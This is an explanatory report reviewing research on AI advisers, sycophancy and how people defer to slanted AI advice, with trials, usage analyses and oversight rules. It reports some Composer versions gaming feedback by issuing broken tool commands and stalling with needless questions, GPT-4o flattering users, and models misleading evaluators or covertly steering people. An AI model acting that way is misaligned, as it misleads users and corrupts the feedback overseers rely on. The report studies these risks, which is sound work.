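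Cursor already used programmers' responses to train its model for suggesting edits, and now also uses them to train Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. It can release an improved version of Composer every five hours. According to the aggregator daily.dev's summary of the company's post, programmers kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

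As a side effect of the training, some versions learned to avoid negative scores by issuing broken commands to their software tools. Others put off making edits by asking programmers unnecessary questions. Composer isn't purely an adviser, because it edits code itself, but its score depended on people's reactions. It learned to avoid situations in which they might react badly, much as the chatbot did when it talked simulated users out of booking.

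### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure with real users began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a new component to the training score, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably also added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, so the ratings weren't necessarily the main cause.

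Ratings then influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users, and the results were good on ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people like, and the comparison with the old version could not correct this because it relied on the same kind of evidence.

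By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company caught the problem quickly, partly because the flattery was so obvious. A model that misbehaved with only a small group of users, like the one in the 2% experiment, might have stayed in use much longer.

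OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users try new versions early. These changes would make a similar failure easier to catch, but they wouldn't remove the reward for agreeable answers.

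In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help, because people may come to regret advice that pleased them at the time. But in Oberman's model, an AI that takes a longer view can also gain more from making people depend on it.

OpenAI has not reported whether people acted on GPT-4o's impulsive suggestions, or whether those who did rated it higher. The episode shows that training a widely used chatbot on users' approval can go wrong, but not that the chatbot learned to get people to act.

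### Real and simulated people

Real people provided the feedback for Meta's chatbot, Cursor's models and GPT-4o, as they did in the diabetes trial. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead human evaluators about the answers to factual and coding questions.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known real-world cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful came from some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but the cases are few, and nobody has shown that the training caused them.

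Williams and colleagues used simulated users in all of their own experiments, as did Kasirzadeh and Evans in their study. The tests in *Honesty to Subterfuge* and those by Højmark and colleagues measured how models respond to scores and graders, not how people respond to advice. With real people, AI systems have learned to win more approval, get more of their suggestions accepted and, in the diabetes trial, probably get more pills taken. The evidence that a chatbot can learn to hide the drawbacks of a harmful action so that more people will take it comes from simulated users.

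## Do people notice and resist when an AI adviser favours one option?

Simulated users react to advice as their designers expect, but real people can compare a recommendation with what they already know, ask a follow-up question or distrust the adviser. Several research groups have run randomised trials to see how often people do these things. In most of the trials, researchers had an AI adviser promote one option, then compared people's choices with those made when the adviser promoted a different option or when there was no adviser.

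The researchers assigned every lean that an adviser had in these trials, so no adviser learned one from users' responses. The trials therefore test only one part of the feedback loop, how an adviser's message affects what people do next. They don't show whether training would produce a lean.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial with 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate what a programme caused from what would have happened anyway. They worked with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs code. The agent did much of the work itself, but it could only advise on the decisions that mattered for the trial. Anthropic's own account, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work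 to an agent still make those decisions themselves.

Each analyst studied data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The cooperative's board wanted to extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, and otherwise to stop it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that each analyst had to make:

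1. Measure productivity as crop yield per hectare, or as yield for each unit of operating cost.
2. Compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels of productivity, or by comparing how productivity changed over time.
3. Assess the service for the whole membership, or only for the farms that had enrolled.
4. Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.
5. Recommend extending the service, or stopping it.

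An expert could defend either option in each case. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German press report, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

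On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues report the effect as 72 percentage points, which is the difference between about 86% of analysts picking an option when the agent favours it and about 14% when the agent favours the alternative. Analysts who had already taken a side were also 53 points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed.

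The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and less certain. The agent's lean on that decision moved it by 17 points (p = 0.069, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect). The lean also increased recommendations that conflicted with analysts' own results by an estimated 23 points, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

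The analysts don't appear to have kept control of the recommendation. The agent's leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Suppose one set of choices gives an estimated benefit of 5% and another gives 2%. An analyst who has accepted the agent's measure and method can then apply the board's threshold independently and still reach a conclusion that the coin flips largely settled. This analysis was exploratory, not one of the registered tests, and with only 50 people it needs repeating.

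Afterwards, the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some of them almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This doesn't prove they were fooled, since someone who accepts a good argument can fairly call the resulting opinion their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't try to determine whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But a manager who read the justifications would have seen little sign that a different coin flip would probably have led to a different analysis.

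The agent also made the work better and faster, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report carried by a Chinese news site. Serious flaws in methods or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it. An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would therefore probably get work that was more independent but had many more errors.

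The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started the trial, so it offers less protection than usual against choosing tests to suit the data. That is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect, but it matters more for the borderline results. All the analysts did the same fictional task, with no reputation or real farm at stake. Both options were also reasonable, so the trial can't show that analysts would have followed the agent if it had favoured a bad method.

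Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably change how much the analysts deferred, although 50 people are too few to rule out moderate differences. Expertise may help more when there are mistakes to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent to take a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. The agent wasn't assigned an option to favour. Participants also chose how much to delegate, so the study can't separate the effect of delegating from differences between people who delegate more and those who delegate less.

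### Advisers with a hidden objective

People have little reason to resist if both options are defensible. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested advisers that promoted options the researchers had designed to be worse (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025; revised version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, September 2026).

The 233 participants each considered three everyday problems, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a fight with a close friend. Each problem had one best option and three inferior ones. An inferior option might be buying a product that didn't exist, buying one that locked the buyer into a subscription, or blaming oneself for a quarrel. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

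Some participants got a neutral adviser. Others got one with a hidden objective. Its instructions gave it 100 points if the user ended up with a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other two and 0 for the best. A third adviser had the same objective and was also given established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. This scoring resembles the uptake scores that developers use in training, but nobody trained these advisers on the results.

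In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either of the slanted advisers, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial problems, the figures were about 60% with the slanted advisers and 28% with the neutral one, according to the results section (the preprint's abstract gives 36% for the neutral one). On either figure, a fair number of people moved towards a bad purchase even after talking to the neutral adviser, which was meant to help them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the journal version, reports shifts towards inferior options of up to 38 percentage points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones.

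The psychological tactics didn't reliably add to the effect, though more people seem to have noticed them. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they suspected an ulterior motive, but in the financial problems, 13% of those with the plain slanted adviser mentioned signs of one, compared with 29% of those whose adviser also used the tactics and none of those with the neutral adviser. In the emotional problems, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. More people would presumably have expressed suspicion if asked, but asking might also have made people suspicious.

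Most people still called the slanted advisers helpful. In the financial problems, 87% did so for the slanted adviser without tactics and 79% for the one with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. User ratings were therefore only a weak sign of the slant. A company that checked only whether most users were satisfied could have released any of the three. Nonalgorithmic raises the same concern about hospitals that judge an AI by surveys of clinicians' satisfaction.

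All the decisions were hypothetical, and changing a rating in an imaginary quarrel has no real consequences. The advisers also had a profile of each participant's personality, which most advisers wouldn't have in that form. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people whose physical or mental health might make the experiment distressing, and such people might be easier to influence.

### An investment with a right answer

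In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) report an online experiment with 3,700 participants, real payments and a choice in which one option was always better. Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented stock index but charged different fees. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

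Someone who invests x units each time ends up with an amount proportional to (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee). For x = 50, that is 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 with fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 with fund B. For x = 100, it is 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B. Fund A is better for investments below about 66.7 units and fund B for larger ones, whatever the index does, so the better choice doesn't depend on the investor's attitude to risk.

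Some investors chose alone, and others consulted an adviser promoting a randomly chosen fund. The AI advisers used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Adviser promotes the better fund | Adviser promotes the worse fund |
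|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot could therefore prevent or cause many mistakes, depending on a line in its instructions. It influenced people more than the lay advisers did, both toward the better fund and toward the worse one. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain because only 200 investors had a professional adviser.

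Greubel and colleagues had expected disclosure to make investors more sceptical. They told one group that the chatbot came from the investor's bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. The disclosure barely changed the effect of promoting the worse fund. The estimate rules out a large benefit from this disclosure, but not a benefit of several percentage points. The disclosure also didn't reveal which fund would earn the bonus, and investors who knew that might have reacted differently. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which people chose sponsored products more often after talking to persuasive chatbots, and explicitly labelling the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

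Being good at the task offered limited protection against bad advice. Among people who had invested at least 67 units, who tended to have higher financial literacy, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the wrong fund. Some of them may have chosen correctly alone by picking the lower percentage fee, which was the right rule for large investments, and it is easier to argue someone out of a rule of thumb than out of a calculation. The people who had invested less gained the most from good advice. Only 28% of them chose correctly alone, compared with 74% when the neutral chatbot promoted the right fund and 86% when the bank's chatbot did.

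Few investors tested what the adviser told them. They could send up to ten messages but most commonly sent just one. Sending more may not have been worth their time. With the experiment's growth rates and exchange rate, choosing the worse fund cost an investor about 6 pence on average for an investment of 100 units, and the average loss was never more than about 9 pence for any investment. The participants may not have known how little was at stake, but their behaviour is still weak evidence of how someone would act when choosing a pension.

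### Advice that left donations unchanged

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect on behaviour. Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

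Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the chatbot may still have moderately reduced donations. The chatbot group gave £4.60 less on average than the group without advice, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. The evidence that human and AI advice had similar effects is somewhat stronger than the evidence that the chatbot had no effect.

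People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It wrote about eight times as many words, shared more facts and gave more reasons. It also affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. With both kinds of adviser, people who felt the adviser had agreed with them tended to consider that adviser less manipulative.

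Unlike in the other trials, the chatbot was not told to favour any amount. Its instructions only described the situation and asked it to stay on topic. When the researchers asked the same model directly how much to donate, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an amount about two-thirds of the time, and the average suggestion was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think it adapted to what each user seemed to want. If so, the trial shows what happens when an AI accommodates people, but provides little evidence about whether they could resist one that pushed them towards a particular choice.

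In another experiment on charitable giving, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate real money by explaining how much good a donation would do. It outperformed professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. So an AI can sometimes influence people's willingness to donate, although the experiment compared it with skilled fundraisers and not with leaving people alone.

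Earlier experiments that Maier and colleagues cite also gave mixed results. Leib and colleagues found that advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI. Babin and Chauhan found that human advice led to more generous behaviour in economic games than AI advice did. Those experiments mostly used one-way messages, so people couldn't argue back.

### More manipulation without more effect

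Google DeepMind ran the largest of these projects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes its nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of promoting one side of an issue. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive people or invent information. A comparison group read information cards that favoured one side. After at least five exchanges, participants stated their views and decided whether to take actions such as committing money.

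The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour in some settings, but the effect varied by topic and country. The number of manipulative techniques in its messages didn't consistently predict how much people changed. This agrees with Sabour and colleagues' finding that psychological tactics added little to the effect of a hidden objective.

These results don't show that people resist manipulation. The comparison group also saw slanted material, so the studies measured only what a conversation adds, not the whole effect of one-sided information. A message can also be very persuasive without tricks. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual information in an AI's replies mattered more than tailoring them to the person. The agent in Anthropic's trial likewise moved most of the analysts with honest arguments.

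For anyone monitoring an adviser, the practical difficulty is that counting suspicious phrases may not reveal how much it influences people. A developer could remove flattery and false urgency from every reply and leave most of the influence intact, because an adviser can also steer people by choosing which true facts to mention. (Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition, which is disputed.)

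### Why the results differ

The biggest reason the results differ is probably whether the adviser was instructed to promote a particular option. The large shifts came from advisers with such instructions. In Maier and colleagues' donation trial, the adviser had none and made much the same suggestions as people did, so there was little reason for the groups to differ.

People's existing opinions may also help them resist. Most adults have some idea of how generous they want to be, and in the donation trial the amount participants named before the conversation strongly predicted what they finally gave. The investors in Bayreuth, by contrast, had never seen the two funds before and had no reason to care about either. Sabour and colleagues found a similar difference within a single trial, where people kept the best option throughout in 30% of the emotional problems but only 13% of the financial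 ones, perhaps because they trusted their own feelings about a friend more than their own knowledge of weight-loss drugs. But an existing opinion isn't always firm, as the analysts who switched sides showed.

The trials give little evidence that people resist better just because a question has a right answer. The adviser's lean had a large effect on both the fund choice, which had a right answer, and the farm analysis, which didn't. Being able to find out the right answer probably does help. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a consistently wrong chatbot far less once they were shown the correct answers. The Bayreuth investors had the formula's inputs in front of them but chose only once, so they couldn't learn from a bad result.

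The effect of higher stakes is harder to judge, because none of these trials varied the stakes while keeping everything else the same. Sabour and colleagues' participants risked nothing, the investors risked pennies, and the analysts worked for an imaginary cooperative. People might check advice more carefully if a mistake would cost them their savings, but they might also rely on it more, because important decisions are often difficult and frightening.

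### Rules that leave the final decision to a person

Many laws and policies address the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to make the final decision. They rely on that person's freedom to ignore the algorithm's advice as a safeguard. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

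Green makes two criticisms of these policies. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They often follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations or training don't reliably fix this. The second is that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the people who bought or built the system.

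Anthropic's trial supports the first criticism and suggests a further problem. Each analyst had full authority over the recommendation, and the agent's direct influence on it was modest. All 50 cases would have satisfied a rule about the final decision. But the choice of measure, method and farms had already strongly influenced the answer. To protect human judgement in work like this, a rule would have to cover earlier decisions, and many of those don't look like decisions to the person making them.

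The best argument for such rules is that a person can still catch gross errors. The trials don't refute this, because few of them gave people gross errors to catch. About a third of the Bayreuth investors chose the better fund despite a chatbot promoting the other, and some of Sabour and colleagues' participants became suspicious without prompting. An official who can stop even a third of the bad decisions may be well worth having. The rules become a problem when an agency treats the official as sufficient protection and approves a system it would otherwise have rejected.

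Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than many of the policies that Green criticised. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as something overseers should be able to remain aware of, particularly when a system provides recommendations for people to act on. Most of these duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

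Awareness alone may not achieve much. The Bayreuth investors knew that the bank had an interest in their choice and followed its chatbot anyway. Article 14's requirement that people be able to oversee a system effectively is more demanding, because a trial could show whether they can. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But two people who consult the same slanted adviser may well make the same mistake, so a second check works best when the second person hasn't seen the advice. Most everyday advice from general chatbots falls outside Article 14, since those uses aren't high-risk under the Act.

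Green would instead put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. For an AI adviser, the evidence could come from a trial like Anthropic's, in which the agency's own staff work with versions that lean in different directions. If staff decisions go the way their version leans 86% of the time, the agency can't count staff approval as an independent check.

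### Asking first, arguing both sides and other remedies

The researchers behind Anthropic's trial suggest that an agent could ask for the user's view before offering its own, or present the strongest argument for each side. They worry that if many teams use the same model with the same default preferences, the teams will seem to agree independently when they are repeating the model's preferences. That would be a particular problem in AI safety research, where the model may be what is being studied.

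The trials give reasons to doubt that asking people for their own answer first will be enough, even though it gives them something to compare the advice with. Analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' trial rated every option before meeting the adviser, and many still moved to a worse one. Neither trial compared people who gave their view first with people who didn't, so asking may have helped somewhat without preventing the shift. Asking first does at least create a record. If a hospital asked doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's, it could count how often they changed their minds and in which direction, and later check whether the changes were improvements.

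Asking users for their view first could also make it easier for a chatbot to simply agree with them. Maier and colleagues' participants stated a preference before they talked to an adviser, and the chatbot usually affirmed what they were planning. If an adviser's score depends on approval, the user's stated preference indicates what will please them. One way to avoid this would be to record the user's view without showing it to the adviser.

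None of these trials tested an adviser that argued both sides. Arguing both sides would probably weaken the effect of any bias, because much of the influence seems to come from the arguments people hear, and the analysts mostly heard the best case for one option. But two-sided advice would take longer to read, and people in a hurry may ask which side the adviser prefers. The adviser could also slant it by giving three arguments for each fund but choosing weak ones for the fund it wasn't promoting, and readers could not easily tell.

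Disclosure is easier and more familiar, but the evidence for it so far is discouraging. A general statement that someone profits from the user's choice didn't noticeably help the Bayreuth investors. A more specific warning, such as "the bank earns more if you choose fund A", would at least let people know which recommendation to distrust. But developers can give such a warning only if they know about the slant, and they may not know about one that an adviser picked up in training.

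Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner also wants to be able to say how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. This is quite practical for the farm analysis, where four decisions with two options each allow 16 versions, and an agent that writes code could run them all. If the service clears the board's threshold in 15 of the 16, the agent's bias hardly matters. If it does so in eight, the board should know that the data don't settle the question, and nobody has to detect bias in the agent's arguments to see this. The person still depends on the agent to list all the important decisions, so a careful analyst would add some of their own.

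Organisations could also use the coin flip themselves. Herdağdelen and colleagues argue that people need ways to measure how much experts defer, and asking the experts is not enough, since so few of the analysts mentioned the agent. A company could occasionally randomise which of two options its AI system favours and then compare its employees' choices. It would have to tell employees that such tests take place and run them only when either option is acceptable. The results would therefore show how far people follow advice on close calls, but not how often they would catch a plainly bad recommendation.

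## Does reliance on AI advice deepen in real use, and what follows for institutions?

Nearly all of those trials lasted a single sitting, so they can't show whether people follow an AI more closely after a year than in the first week. To find out, researchers have to watch people use AI in their own lives or test the same people repeatedly. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but often analyse each one separately. Academic researchers have followed much smaller groups for weeks or months.

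### A million and a half conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week of December 2025. They looked for signs of what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person has false beliefs about their situation, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

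A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One Claude model screened out conversations where these distortions were hardly relevant, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

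| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

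Far fewer conversations contained signs that a distortion had actually happened, with 0.048% showing them for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say it didn't sound like them. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to the conversation.

In most of the conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on. A user would voice a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build a larger theory on the confirmation. Anthropic stresses that users asked for this kind of help and usually accepted it with little resistance. Claude went along with them rather than steering them. Users were free to ignore the advice throughout, but they chose to let Claude decide.

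Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values because of Claude. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave good ratings, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect advice that people regret, but not errors that people never discover.

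Sharma and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's training would reward disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one rated highest by a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. The share of disempowering replies changed little when there were more answers to choose from, so the preference model didn't discourage them, though it also didn't encourage them as raw ratings might have.

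### Why a rising trend doesn't show rising reliance

The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The researchers couldn't follow any one person from one conversation to the next, so the rise doesn't establish that people were becoming more dependent on Claude.

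The trend could arise even if nobody relied on the chatbot more than before. Suppose, with invented figures, that users with practical questions rate 900 conversations, of which 1% are worrying, and users who want personal guidance rate 100, of which 10% are worrying. Overall, 19 of the 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, or 1.9%. A year later the chatbot makes fewer simple mistakes, so the practical users have less to complain about and rate only 300 conversations. If the guidance users still rate 100 and the percentage in each group stays the same, 13 of the 400 rated conversations are worrying, or 3.25%, a rise of more than two-thirds.

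Sharma and colleagues consider this explanation and several others. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the increase. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or new versions of Claude may have behaved differently. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, but it took several months, and a change of model alone would have caused a sudden jump.

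### Following the same people

The clearest evidence that an AI's influence can build up over repeated exchanges comes from a laboratory experiment. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy, and favouring the more common answer helped it predict them.

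A new group then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their mind. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, "more sad" rose from 50.7% of their initial answers in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they weren't copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead did not drift this way.

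Oberman's model assumes that what a person would do without advice stays the same. In this experiment that behavior changed, so counting how often people switched to the network's answer would miss part of the network's influence.

Growing influence can also help people. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. They became more accurate after working with an accurate algorithm and more biased after working with a biased one. The two effects were equally large, but people believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. None of these systems learned from the people it advised, so the experiments tested only the human half of the feedback loop.

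Trials that last for weeks have given mixed results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. In their updated analysis, they found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the trial did not randomise the amount of use. The link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

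Larger four-week trials with 3,534 people, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), did find effects. Researchers adjusted the inner workings of AI models to make them seek a closer relationship with the user. People enjoyed these models less as the weeks passed, yet they showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. A developer who measured only enjoyment would have missed the attachment.

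The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,364 people, bears more directly on advice. People generally preferred to ask friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with a sycophantic AI than among those with a neutral one. The shift appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a first impression than slowly deepening reliance. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI in a single conversation were more likely to choose an AI next time, although the researchers asked them immediately afterwards.

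*LLMs as Oracles* reports that people's use of a sycophantic AI as an oracle on personal questions rose significantly over three weeks, while the rise with a balanced AI was smaller and not significant. But a direct comparison found no difference between the two trends (p = 0.99), so sycophancy may not have contributed to the increase. Familiarity alone might explain it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every group found their chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it.

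The longest of these studies, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), covers about 14 months. It surveyed 114 American adults who had taken part in an earlier experiment. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, which is still close to the bottom. Scores rose for 41% of participants and stayed the same or fell for the rest. There was no comparison group without AI, and AI improved and spread a great deal over the period, so the study can't identify what caused the rise.

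In the earlier experiment, some participants had to discuss personal and emotional matters with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. A year later, their dependence was not reliably different from that of the other participants. Trouble controlling AI use was linked more closely to using it to manage feelings and overcome difficulties than to using it often.

None of these studies tracked what share of a person's decisions followed the advice. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) urges researchers to find out where consulting an AI turns into deferring to it, and where people remain sceptical. A good test would record the same people's decisions every few months, with and without the AI.

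### Losing a skill

People can lose a skill without losing control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't count this as disempowerment, because the person still gets where they want to go. People can also lose control while keeping the skill, as when someone who is able to write to their partner lets a chatbot write every message.

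An adviser gains influence when people lose the skill they need to judge its advice. A driver who can't read a map can still refuse a suggested route, but can't tell whether it's a bad one.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments on mathematics and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. They did better with an AI assistant, but when the researchers took it away after only 10 to 15 minutes, their performance dropped sharply and they gave up more easily, particularly if they had used it to get direct answers. People are unlikely to forget much mathematics in that time, so the drop probably reflects a lack of practice and less willingness to struggle with a problem. We can't tell from such short sessions what months of use would do.

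To measure lasting loss of skill, researchers would need to assign AI use at random and later test people without it, including on unfamiliar problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recommends this after examining data that could not isolate AI's effect. Students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap might have little to do with AI.

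Ehsan and colleagues spent a year studying how cancer specialists used AI. According to Suh and colleagues' summary of that study, immediate improvements in performance could conceal a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. A hospital that measured only how well its doctors did with the AI could miss this loss until the system failed or gave bad advice.

### Many offices with one adviser

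A second opinion is worth less if both people consult the same AI, and the same goes for whole offices.

Suppose nine regional offices each have to choose between two equally defensible policies. If each office decides independently and is equally likely to choose either policy, seven or more will agree only 18% of the time. Now suppose they all consult a model that recommends the same policy to every office, and each follows the recommendation 86% of the time, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. Seven or more will then agree 88% of the time. A minister who saw eight offices recommend the same policy might see this as strong evidence for it, even though most of the agreement came from the model.

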